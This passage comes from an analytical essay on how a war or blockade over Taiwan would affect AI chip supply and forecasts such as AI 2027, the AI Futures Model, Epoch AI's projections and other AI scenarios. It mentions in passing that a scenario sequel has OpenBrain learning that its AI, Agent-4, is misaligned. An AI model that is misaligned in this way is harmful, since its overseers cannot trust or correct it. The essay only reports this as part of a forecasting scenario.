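These losses are large, but they don't translate directly into a delay. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. In their story, compute keeps growing at its usual rate while AI speeds up the work on algorithms, which by June 2027 are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI's help. Algorithms then contribute about ten times as much progress as compute, so freezing the stock of chips at that point would directly remove only about a tenth of the progress.

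The true effect would be larger, because OpenBrain is heavily bottlenecked by compute for experiments. Dean expects OpenBrain to increase the share of its compute used for experiments from 14% to 35% during 2027. OpenBrain could offset some of the loss by taking chips from customers.

An earlier war would cause a longer delay. In the second half of 2026, AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so growth in compute still provides about a third of total progress. If the stock of compute stopped growing in July 2026, the superhuman coder that OpenBrain builds in March 2027 would arrive about four months late. This rough estimate again leaves out the effect of having fewer chips for experiments.

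The American government could also make up for much of the loss by pooling existing chips. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to give OpenBrain the other companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. If a conflict that month left 70 million H100-equivalents, OpenBrain would have 35 million of them under the plan. With neither the war nor the plan, it would have 20% of 100 million, or 20 million. A Chinese attack could therefore leave OpenBrain with more compute than in peacetime, if it led the president to carry out the plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the plan would be a legal and political nightmare if the other companies resisted, but a war over Taiwan would probably make it much easier.

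This makes the hawks' advice look poor by August 2027. Attacking Taiwan would cut off only chips that TSMC has yet to make, and the race will be over in a few months. Immediately after an attack, the United States would still have seven times as much compute as China. China would lose chips too. Nearly half of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents it adds in the year to mid-2026 are smuggled or imported, mostly Nvidia chips made by TSMC. If China's leaders wanted to stop OpenBrain quickly, attacking its data centres would make more sense.

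An attack in mid-2026 would have made more sense for China than a later one, because more of the chips that OpenBrain needed did not exist yet. China also makes more than half of its new chip supply itself, so it would have lost proportionally less than the United States. AI 2027 never explains why China's leaders reject the idea, but at that point the General Secretary has only just become convinced that AGI matters, so he plausibly wouldn't risk a world war over it.

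### Why leaving the war out is reasonable

Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write one plausible story, and peace is the likelier outcome over the two years and nine months between publication in April 2025 and the end of 2027. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a hazard rate of about 3% a year from the superforecasters, which implies about an 8% chance of a conflict in that period.

The way *AI 2027* was written also favours peace. Its writers started in the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and many times threw away the whole draft and started over. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, war is never the most likely next event in any given month. A careful writer using this method would therefore almost never include a war, even in a story that covers decades and in which war at some point is more likely than not. All stories built from likely steps have this limitation, but it does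 little harm in *AI 2027* because the story covers a short period.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* web page explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also describe the scenario as one of many possible futures. They compare their project to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is useful even though nobody can predict how such a war would go.

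AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and decide what each would do, and on feedback from more than 100 people. This makes it unlikely that the authors forgot about Taiwan, and the repeated discussions in Beijing confirm that they didn't. But the number of exercises is weak evidence that leaving out a war was correct. It would help more to know how often the players representing China attacked Taiwan, and what happened to AI progress when they did.

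### Why it is still a problem

An 8% chance of war may be about right for the real world as it looked in 2025, but the world of the story is much more dangerous. China's leaders come to believe that they are about to lose control of their own future, and they are preparing an invasion. If there were a 10% chance of conflict at each of the four moments when the story brings up Taiwan (mid-2026, February 2027, August 2027 and December 2027), the chance of at least one conflict would be 34%. Peace would still be the most likely outcome, so the authors could still choose it for their story. But readers who conclude that an AI race like this one would probably pass without a war should put the risk at about one in three, rather than one in twelve.

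The omission is harder to defend in the compute forecast, which isn't a story. Dean describes his production section as an informed forecast that is relatively independent of the scenario. Others can therefore reasonably use his 100 million figure in their own work, and they may not notice that it leaves out the risk of war.

Allowing for a conflict hardly changes the average. If there is an 8% chance of a conflict before the end of 2027, and any conflict cuts off 90% of new supply until then, the expected stock falls from 100 million to about 95 million H100-equivalents. Dean's guesses about packaging could easily be wrong by more than that. The range of outcomes changes much more, because the stock averages only about 45 million in the cases where a conflict happens. Dean gives a single path for the stock, which doesn't show this possibility. One sentence saying that the forecast assumes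 no conflict would have fixed most of the problem.

The short-horizon argument is also weaker for the authors' later dates. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when *AI 2027* came out. The same hazard rate gives a 16% chance of a conflict by the end of 2030, twice the risk for 2027.

### A rival scenario and a sequel

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. One reader wrote a scenario in which a war slows chip production so much that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. The team replied that it was the best entry so far in overall quality but fell short of their standard, mainly because it ended too soon. They accepted the delay for the sake of argument, but wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029, how long AGI would take to arrive, and how that would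 end for humanity.

This is a fair criticism of the rival scenario, because a story that stops at the war doesn't show how the AI race ends. One commenter argued that both countries would reach similarly dangerous AI by 2030 even if Taiwan's chip industry were destroyed. But the reply doesn't address the possibility that the war comes first. A delay of two or three years would make nearly every date in *AI 2027* wrong and give governments and safety researchers time that they don't have in either ending.

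The AI Futures Project has since written its own variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which differs from the original in two key ways. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only one month behind it going into 2027. This reflects the real industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. OpenBrain also responds differently when it learns that Agent-4 is misaligned. Neither change is about Taiwan or the supply of chips.

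A chip cutoff would be harder to cope with if the race between American companies were closer. In the original story, OpenBrain is so far ahead that the president can plausibly give it the other companies' data centres. If three companies were a month apart, he would have to choose between them or force them to merge, and until he did, each would have only the chips it already had.

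## The AI Futures Model and Epoch AI: projections without a war term

Nearly nine months after *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model that had supported the story. The new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives a probability distribution over the dates of several AI milestones, so the best defence of the story, that peace was more likely than war, doesn't apply to the new model.

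### How the model turns compute into a date

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well. It needs "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Later milestones include Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its 2026 forecasts.

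The calculation starts from the modellers' projections of how much compute and human labour the leading company will have over time. Some of the compute trains new AI models, and some runs the experiments researchers need to find better algorithms. Good ideas get harder to find as research goes on. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

The modellers then estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In the December version, they base this estimate on time horizons, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures on coding tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The modellers guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have and extrapolate the trend to that point. They expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially,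 because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

The model also includes a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI arrives sooner. The modellers run the calculation repeatedly with different parameter values, and the results form their distribution.

### Where a loss of chips would enter

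The modellers think growth in compute could soon slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, energy and hiring, and the AI Futures Project told one commenter that its projected growth in compute and labour slows over time. But these limits only make the stock of chips grow more slowly. A blockade could stop most of the growth at once, and the December post gives no probability for that.

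To add a war to the model, a user could start by lowering the compute projection, which would slow both training and research. The automated workers would be affected less, because by definition an Automated Coder can do its job with 5% of the company's compute and a Superhuman AI Researcher with 1%.

The group's revisions show how much the projected date depends on compute. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model puts a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder) in December 2031, about five years later than the most similar version of the old model. The group attributes about one of those years to slower projected growth in compute and labour, and about another to counting experiment compute, which the old model left out. If revisions that don't involve a war can move the date by a year or more, losing most new chips could too.

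The length of the delay would depend on whether algorithms keep improving without new chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, which implies that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projected, compute and algorithms contribute almost equally to progress. A one-year freeze in compute would then delay progress by about six months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and by a full year if they stopped improving too.

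The evidence for the pessimistic case is limited. The paper tests its theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and finds that time horizon rises roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it can't show that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of better algorithms. The AI Futures Model probably falls between the two cases, because its research depends on both labour and experiments.

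A chip shortage would matter even after AI had automated AI research. In the model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so a company would need more chips to keep up the pace. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last. A war that began this late might hardly slow progress in those simulations, but it could delay many of the others, including some where progress towards superintelligence stalls until more compute arrives.

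### What the forecasters add to the model's output

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't fully trust their model, so each adjusts its output to get an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and the possibility that training data becomes a bottleneck. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

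Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He discusses many more considerations than Lifland, including his intuition that the Automated Coder is less than five years away, AI's difficulty learning on the job, flaws in METR's measurements, the growth of AI revenue, and some private information.

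War over Taiwan is on neither list. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes doesn't cover it, because he describes these as bugs and conceptual errors in the model. One could still defend the omission because the average effect is small. If there is a 17% chance of a conflict before the milestone, and it would cause a two-year delay, the average delay is only about four months, compared with Lifland's adjustment of about a year and a half for other reasons.

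One of Kokotajlo's arguments also implicitly assumes peace. He thinks that if AGI takes longer to arrive, the jump to superintelligence may be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then. That makes sense if AGI is late because the algorithms are hard to find, but if a blockade causes the delay, much of that compute won't exist.

### The complaint about the missing warning

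*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared on the forum LessWrong after the December model, probably in early 2026. Its author accepts models that leave out shocks from outside AI, as long as the forecaster clearly flags the omission. The post's main example of forecasts that fail to flag it is the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts.

This criticism is fair, mostly because readers who see the label "all things considered" will assume that the forecaster has considered a war over Taiwan, where nearly all AI chips are made.

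The post argues more broadly that China might attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building barges for landing troops, and it practises amphibious landings with civilian ferries. Some analysts think its military wants to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027. Its leaders may also expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken China later, and Xi Jinping, then 72, may want Taiwan as his legacy. None of this gives a probability of attack, and China could also use such preparations to threaten Taiwan without invading.

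The AI Futures Project reports that in its tabletop exercises "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded", and a few games escalate to a world war. The exercises start in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when AI is already good enough to alarm governments, so they offer little evidence about an invasion that happens for reasons that predate that alarm.

The post's author conceded that ignoring an unrelated war was reasonable when many people expected AI to take off around 2027, but argued that it no longer was, because the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected takeoff in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's reply addressed the dates rather than the argument about war. He found the claim misleading and posted a graph of how his and Lifland's forecasts had changed. The author changed the sentence to say that only some of the forecasters had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, and added that their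 models still gave it a substantial chance of arriving before 2030.

Another commenter doubted that the correction mattered. On this commenter's reading, Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave the Automated Coder at most a 27% chance of arriving by January 2028, so even on their forecasts a war in 2027 would probably come first.

### Shorter timelines in 2026

Soon afterwards, both forecasters moved their medians for the Automated Coder to much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, puts Kokotajlo's in mid-2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

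Nearly all the reasons Kokotajlo (2026) gives are about how well AI writes code. METR had published an improved version of its measurements, and new AI models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

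A shorter timeline leaves less time for a war to start. The table shows the chance of a Taiwan conflict between the date of each forecast and its median, using the 2021 superforecasters' hazard rate of 3% a year. For Lifland's earlier median, the table uses early 2032, as in the April update, though the December post had mid-2032.

| Forecaster | Median in December 2025 | Chance of a conflict first | Median in April 2026 | Chance of a conflict first |
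|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | 11% | mid-2028 | 7% |
| Lifland | early 2032 | 17% | mid-2030 | 12% |

The update therefore reduced the risk by about a third. That weakens the post's argument but doesn't refute it, especially since the prediction markets the post cites gave much higher odds of war.

The medians also don't show the slower half of each distribution. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecasts in the group's second-quarter update, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance that it takes longer, and by January 2035 the same hazard rate gives a 23% chance of a conflict. The slower AI progress is, the more time there is for a war to start, and a war could also be the reason progress is slow.

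In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group now prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers, for which Kokotajlo gives median estimates: uplift is now 2x, uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

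This calculation doesn't include compute, so a loss of chips could change the result only if someone guessed a longer doubling time. The full model includes compute, but Halstead notes that nobody has updated its projections since December.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence about how fast AI progresses in peacetime, but the three dates would match just as closely whether the risk of a blockade was 1% or 50%.

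*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, also uses a date from the near end of the group's range. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

### A condition that almost covers war

In the second-quarter update, the group also admits that it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nothing held AI back. Its supplementary materials had implied that it was adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite.

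From now on, the forecasts are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". The group thinks this is more informative than accounting for the chances of various levels of slowdown.

The new warning largely addresses the complaint in the LessWrong post, but it also makes the earlier forecasts harder to interpret. Readers can't tell whether the December and April medians were meant to include non-technical delays, and Kokotajlo and Lifland may have meant different things.

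The condition does not clearly rule out a war. The group's example is a government that intervenes to slow AI down. A Chinese blockade would not be a decision to slow AI down, and it would change what is technically feasible. A company that made the best use of its remaining chips would still be going as fast as it could. Most readers will probably take the condition to exclude wars as well, so the forecasts are best treated as no-war forecasts. The group could have removed the ambiguity by adding "and no interruption to Taiwan's chip exports".

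There is a good case for publishing a forecast that assumes no war, because few AI forecasters know much about the Chinese military, and a reader with better information can combine the forecast with their own probability of war. But the reader also needs a forecast for the world in which war happens, and the group hasn't published one. The group also still calls its adjusted forecasts "all-things-considered", although they no longer include the risk of war.

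The group could probably produce the missing forecast without much work. It has rebuilt the model to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI. A blockade would also reduce that compute, so much of the rebuilt model should apply.

### Epoch AI's projections

In Epoch AI's projections to 2030 and beyond, the main limits on compute are money and construction times. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations will grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. It derives these counts from inputs such as total investment and how developers distribute compute.

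A war would probably distort this projection less than it would distort a forecast of AGI. The threshold is fixed, so the chips that trained the first ten models could keep training others of the same size during a blockade, and the count would keep rising, though more slowly. Growth in the size of the largest models would slow more, because each new record requires more chips than the last.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), comes closer to representing a supply problem. It links investment in compute to automation and economic growth, and it includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. Users can change those parameters and could imitate a shortage by raising the adjustment costs, but these costs only represent the difficulty of building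 more factories, not the loss of existing ones.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. A lead time is the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Developers once needed to rent only a little compute. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of chips, and to go further they need new data centres and more fabs, which take much longer to build. Developers also prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time, so that they can stop if the results disappoint, and the lead time grows with each step.

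Slower growth in peacetime would reduce the shortfall from a Taiwan conflict. But long lead times would also slow the recovery, because a developer can't plan a large new data centre until it knows when the chips will arrive.

Investment, adjustment costs and lead times all change Epoch AI's numbers. None of them is a chance that Taiwan's output suddenly disappears.

### The Iran war as a worked supply shock

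Epoch AI did analyse a geopolitical shock after it happened. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on 10 April during a shaky ceasefire, examines what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

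The closure cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by about 20%, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, so the disruption could affect the fabs that make AI chips and the memory they use.

Epoch AI thinks higher electricity prices wouldn't stop AI chip production, mainly because electricity is a tiny part of what an AI chip costs. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that cost around $3 billion, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so the price of electricity would have to rise about 17-fold before the company made a loss, even if it charged its customers nothing extra. Nvidia could also pay more, since its gross margin is 70–75%.

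The worst estimate Epoch AI cites is much milder than that. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies thought a one-year closure might almost quadruple European gas prices. If Taiwan's electricity prices rose as much, TSMC's electricity bill would rise from about 3% to about 12% of its 2024 revenue.

A government could also ration electricity, but Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea would cut off other businesses before their chipmakers. Taiwan's government said a major gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs. Epoch AI also expects chipmakers to be among the last to run short after the loss of Qatar's helium, because they can probably outbid most other buyers.

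The effect on data centres depends more on where they are. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't push up American prices. In Europe and Asia, existing data centres would probably keep running, because the electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while renting one out brings in over $15,000. New projects have thinner margins, and Epoch AI thinks a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some of them. Developers might then build in the United States instead.

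Epoch AI considers money from the Gulf the most important direct channel. Iran had attacked Amazon and Oracle data centres in the region and threatened Stargate UAE, a very large data centre under construction for OpenAI. Gulf investors also supply tens of billions of dollars a year to AI, and they would have less to invest if the region couldn't export oil. But total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, most of it from large American technology companies.

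The analysis concludes that the war "won't be a huge deal for the AI sector" unless it escalates dramatically. TSMC's record profit in the third quarter of 2026 fits this conclusion, but it doesn't show how the fabs would have managed after a year without Gulf gas. The analysis rates each risk as low, medium or high, but doesn't estimate how many chips would be lost or how long AGI would be delayed.

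### Why a blockade would be different

Nearly every step of this analysis depends on chipmakers being able to outbid other buyers. A blockade would stop deliveries at any price, so the analysis is not evidence that AI could also withstand a Taiwan conflict.

| | Closure of Hormuz | Blockade of Taiwan by sea and air |
|---|---|---|
| Gas for Taiwan | Costs more | Stops arriving; stocks last weeks at best |
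| Helium for TSMC | Costs more | Stops arriving |
| Finished AI chips | Leave as usual | Can't leave |
| Existing American data centres | Keep running | Keep running |
| New American data centres | Little affected | Can't get most of their chips |

A friendly country's promise to supply gas would also help much less, because its ships would have to get past the Chinese navy.

Epoch AI's figures are more useful for analyzing a quarantine that stops gas tankers but leaves the airports open. TSMC needs about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, and at least 60% of the island's electricity comes from sources other than gas. If only gas stopped, the government could in principle keep every fab running by cutting off other users. This would be politically painful, and there would be far less electricity to share if coal and oil stopped too. But a quarantine of gas alone might take longer to stop chip production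 than Taiwan's small gas stocks would imply.

The analysis lists spillovers to other theatres among the things it can't model, so its forecast openly leaves out a war over Taiwan.

### Europe 2031's inherited assumption

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, appears to have inherited Dean's unstated assumption of peace. Its compute forecast draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work from April 2025, which it credits with an estimate of 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. (It measures compute by the power that data centres can draw.)

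*Europe 2031* lowers that figure to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, still more than ten times the 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The main reason for the lower figure is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. *Europe 2031* projects that annual growth in compute will fall from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031.

The forecast then checks this total against the number of machines. There should be around 700 by 2031, which could in theory make enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts. If only half of that capacity went to AI, it would still be enough for 390–430 gigawatts.

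That is a sensible test of whether the industry could physically make the chips. But it counts every machine as available, and given TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing, a large fraction of them must be in Taiwan. The forecast allows for bottlenecks in memory and packaging and for data centres that companies announce but never build, but it doesn't mention Taiwan or war. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance of a conflict before the end of 2031 is about 15%.

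*Europe 2031* correctly notes that the earlier compute forecast "does not presuppose" the AI Futures Project's other predictions about AI progress, but the forecast still assumes that TSMC keeps shipping chips.

The effect of a war on compute projections would depend heavily on when it started. If compute is growing 2.2-fold a year, a year without new supply leaves the world with 45% of the compute it expected by the end of it, compared with 80% if growth is 1.25-fold. *Europe 2031* predicts that growth will slow, so a single year without new chips would affect its later figures less, but a war that started in 2027 and lasted for years would invalidate them all.

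The omission matters most for the policy that *Europe 2031* favours. In its epilogue, Europe triples its share of the world's compute from 5% to 15%, or about 55 gigawatts, by 2031. Because large data centres take years to build, most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031. If war broke out, the United States would already have filled most of its data centres with chips, while Europe would still be waiting for many of the chips it had planned to buy.

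## Other AI scenarios: where China moves on Taiwan and where it does not

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant, and nobody builds superhuman AI before 2030. The story appeared on LessWrong within days of *AI 2027* and seems to be the prize entry that the AI Futures Project praised but found too short. Its author doesn't consider this scenario the most likely one, but wrote it to show that the future in *AI 2027* isn't inevitable.

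In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), China blockades Taiwan in 2034. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five scenarios with two endings each, and China moves against Taiwan in two of the ten endings. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible states of the AI competition between the United States and China, with no conflict in either.

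| Scenario | Purpose | Chinese action | Cause | Taiwan's fabs | AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (April 2025) | Offer an alternative to *AI 2027* | Invasion, late 2026 | Too little compute; already planned | TSMC's engineers destroy their plant | Nearly stalls by late 2027 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (November 2025) | Describe the author's central expectation | Blockade, late 2034 | American cyberattacks | No reported damage | China reaches superintelligence first |
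| CFG, "Hot war" (2025) | Help governments test policies | Invasion, August 2028 | Fear of American superhuman AI; already planned | Destroyed | Research automation halts |
| CFG, "Multipolar world" (2025) | Same | Blockade, August 2028 | Same | No reported damage | Progress continues under restrictions |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Argue for tighter export controls | None | – | Keep producing | Depends on American policy |

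### Why AI stalls in the "Optimistic" timeline

In one scenario, a trade war in 2025 grows into a depression that bankrupts many AI companies. By early 2026 the United States gets very few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain, the leading AI company (borrowed from *AI 2027*), scavenges existing chips instead of ordering new ones. China has too few chips to catch up, so it moves its long-planned invasion of Taiwan forward by a year or two. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from Taiwan.

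China had hoped to gain the lead in compute, but the destruction of TSMC's plant ends that hope. Both countries start building enormous replacement plants, which even optimists expect to take more than four years to build. OpenBrain still has the world's largest computing cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones.

The United States had already lost most of its Taiwanese chip supply before the invasion, so the war mainly stops that supply from recovering. The president then worsens OpenBrain's shortage by limiting the share of chips it can keep for itself.

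The author says the story takes most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027* and differs mainly in its politics. But under *AI 2027*'s assumptions, a chip shortage alone probably wouldn't stop AI. Even a freeze that began in July 2026, months before the story's invasion, would delay the superhuman coder by only about four months or somewhat more.

The "Optimistic" timeline therefore also depends on AI being of limited help in research. By early 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent has an AI called A1 that can match a talented human at AI research. DeepCent runs thousands of copies, but they think so much alike that together they are worth about ten extremely fast researchers, and research only triples in speed. The timeline also assumes that efficiency can improve only about 100-fold before it reaches theoretical limits.

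If algorithms normally improve about 3.5-fold a year, DeepCent could progress at three times that pace for about 15 months before reaching even a 100-fold limit on algorithmic improvement. In the story, computing costs only halve by the end of 2027. The shortage of chips for experiments could explain part of this, but the rest comes from a pessimistic assumption about algorithms, which would slow AI in peacetime too.

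One commenter on the story expected a similar slowdown without a war if reliable AI agents failed to appear. The commenter reasoned that a single training system would cost about $100 billion by 2027, after which compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve. This scenario now looks less likely because agents already write much of the code at leading AI companies.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reworks *AI 2027*'s timeline and compute figures, assuming that China invades, to estimate when OpenBrain and DeepCent would each have AI that makes research 150 times faster. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches that benchmark by November 2027 in the race ending and by early 2028 in the slowdown ending. This approach isolates the war's effect better than one that also adds a depression and a new theory of AI research.

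### A blockade after most of the race

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* is by romeo, almost certainly Romeo Dean, who wrote *AI 2027*'s compute forecast. romeo spent three Sundays on the story and warns that it isn't very well researched, but still considers it a central account of how AI will probably go.

For most of the story, China catches up by expanding its own chip industry. In late 2026 it raises its annual chip subsidies from about $40 billion to $120 billion. By 2031 it mass-produces 3-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines, and its robots then help build fabs much faster than people could. The story splits into two branches in January 2033, when AI companies fully automate coding.

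In the fast branch, an American company builds a superintelligence by the end of that summer, and Taiwan plays no part. In the slow branch, China takes the lead in chip production in early 2034. The United States fears losing the race and sabotages Chinese AI companies more recklessly. China discovers the cyberattacks, sabotages American AI in return and blockades Taiwan. By then the United States has moved much of its chip production home, so it loses only 40% of its supply of new chips.

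The blockade makes little difference to who wins. American companies spend two to three times as much as China on AI chips, but Chinese chips provide five times as much compute per dollar. China is therefore already adding about 1.7 to 2.5 times as much compute as the United States. The blockade raises that ratio to between 2.8 and 4.2.

China's AIs become superhuman researchers by April 2035, only about half a year after the blockade starts. If the American stock of compute had been growing 1.6-fold a year, in line with Western chip production, losing 40% of new supply for those six months would leave it only about 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The mutual sabotage, China's industrial lead and its wider use of AI matter more than this loss. The conflict then grows into a war of drones and robots, which China wins.

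*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites this story as an example of a forecast in which China waits until 2034 and then acts only because of AI. The complaint is reasonable, since a hazard rate of 3% a year implies about a 24% chance of a conflict between the story's publication and late 2034. A war in 2028 would also damage American AI far more than the story's blockade does, because less production would have moved out of Taiwan by then.

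The long peace makes sense as far as the AI race is concerned. For much of the story, many in Beijing expect China to win in the long run because of its factories and power plants, so China has little reason to attack to win the race. It could still attack over Taiwan itself. The story's account of the race also depends on China catching up quickly in lithography. That pace was romeo's median forecast, but romeo now puts it at about the 30th percentile. If China took longer, the United States would have less reason for the sabotage that provokes the blockade.

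### CFG's two attacks

CFG makes Taiwan's fabs an explicit assumption of its "Arms race" scenario, along with Dutch lithography machines and American chip designs. Early in the scenario, American intelligence finds evidence that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029, and classified wargames suggest that the United States might not be able to stop the invasion.

AI then gives China another reason to attack. By late 2026 both governments have secret national AI projects, and American companies still depend on chips from Taiwan. Export controls have already cut China off from those chips, so it has less to lose by stopping production. In February 2028 an American cyberattack shuts off much of the power to China's main AI site and sets the Chinese programme back by a month. China's president fears that American AI could soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless. In July he proposes that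 both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to what China does in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it sees no way to check whether China would comply.

In the "Hot war" ending, Chinese troops land a month later. Thousands of American drones emerge from hidden storage sites, and soon afterwards TSMC's plants explode. CFG doesn't specify who destroyed them, though the order of events suggests the United States did. As China starts to lose, it strikes American data centres, and the United States strikes Chinese ones back.

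Most estimates of a war's effect on AI assume that the existing stock of chips survives. Those chips might not survive if both governments saw data centres as military targets. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that even in a war that starts for reasons other than AGI, leaders might come to see its importance during the fighting and attack each other's fabs and data centres, which could delay AGI significantly.

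In the "Multipolar world" ending, China blockades Taiwan instead. The United States gives China 72 hours to stop, China threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the two sides make a deal. The United States pauses some of its military AI programmes and forgoes further export restrictions on AI hardware. Outside auditors move into major data centres and chip plants.

This blockade changes the AI race mainly through the deal that ends it. The post on Taiwan war timelines also warns that China might win looser export controls, or even access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, in such a deal. A forecaster who counts only the chips lost during a blockade would miss that effect, because a blockade of a few weeks might barely reduce the world's compute but still give China a much larger share of it later.

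CFG also includes the war in a separate numerical projection, which is unusual among scenario writers. In its "Arms race" scenario, the largest AI training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year, and growth then slows gradually. In "Hot war", the invasion pushes growth below that trend, and progress in automating AI research stops abruptly. In "Multipolar world", automation of AI research continues steadily through 2029. CFG intends these projections to illustrate its stories and considers the differences between them more useful than any single number.

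### How Taiwan dropped out of CFG's main variables

CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, including a severe disruption of Taiwan's AI chip supply by an invasion, a blockade or a full-scale quarantine. It then narrowed the list to nine core factors, each of which either happens or doesn't, and filtered and grouped the 512 possible combinations into scenarios.

CFG left disruption of Taiwan's chip supply out of its final nine factors, classing it as "upstream", meaning that it matters mostly through its effects on other factors. For example, losing TSMC might prevent AI from automating AI research, and automated research is already one of the nine.

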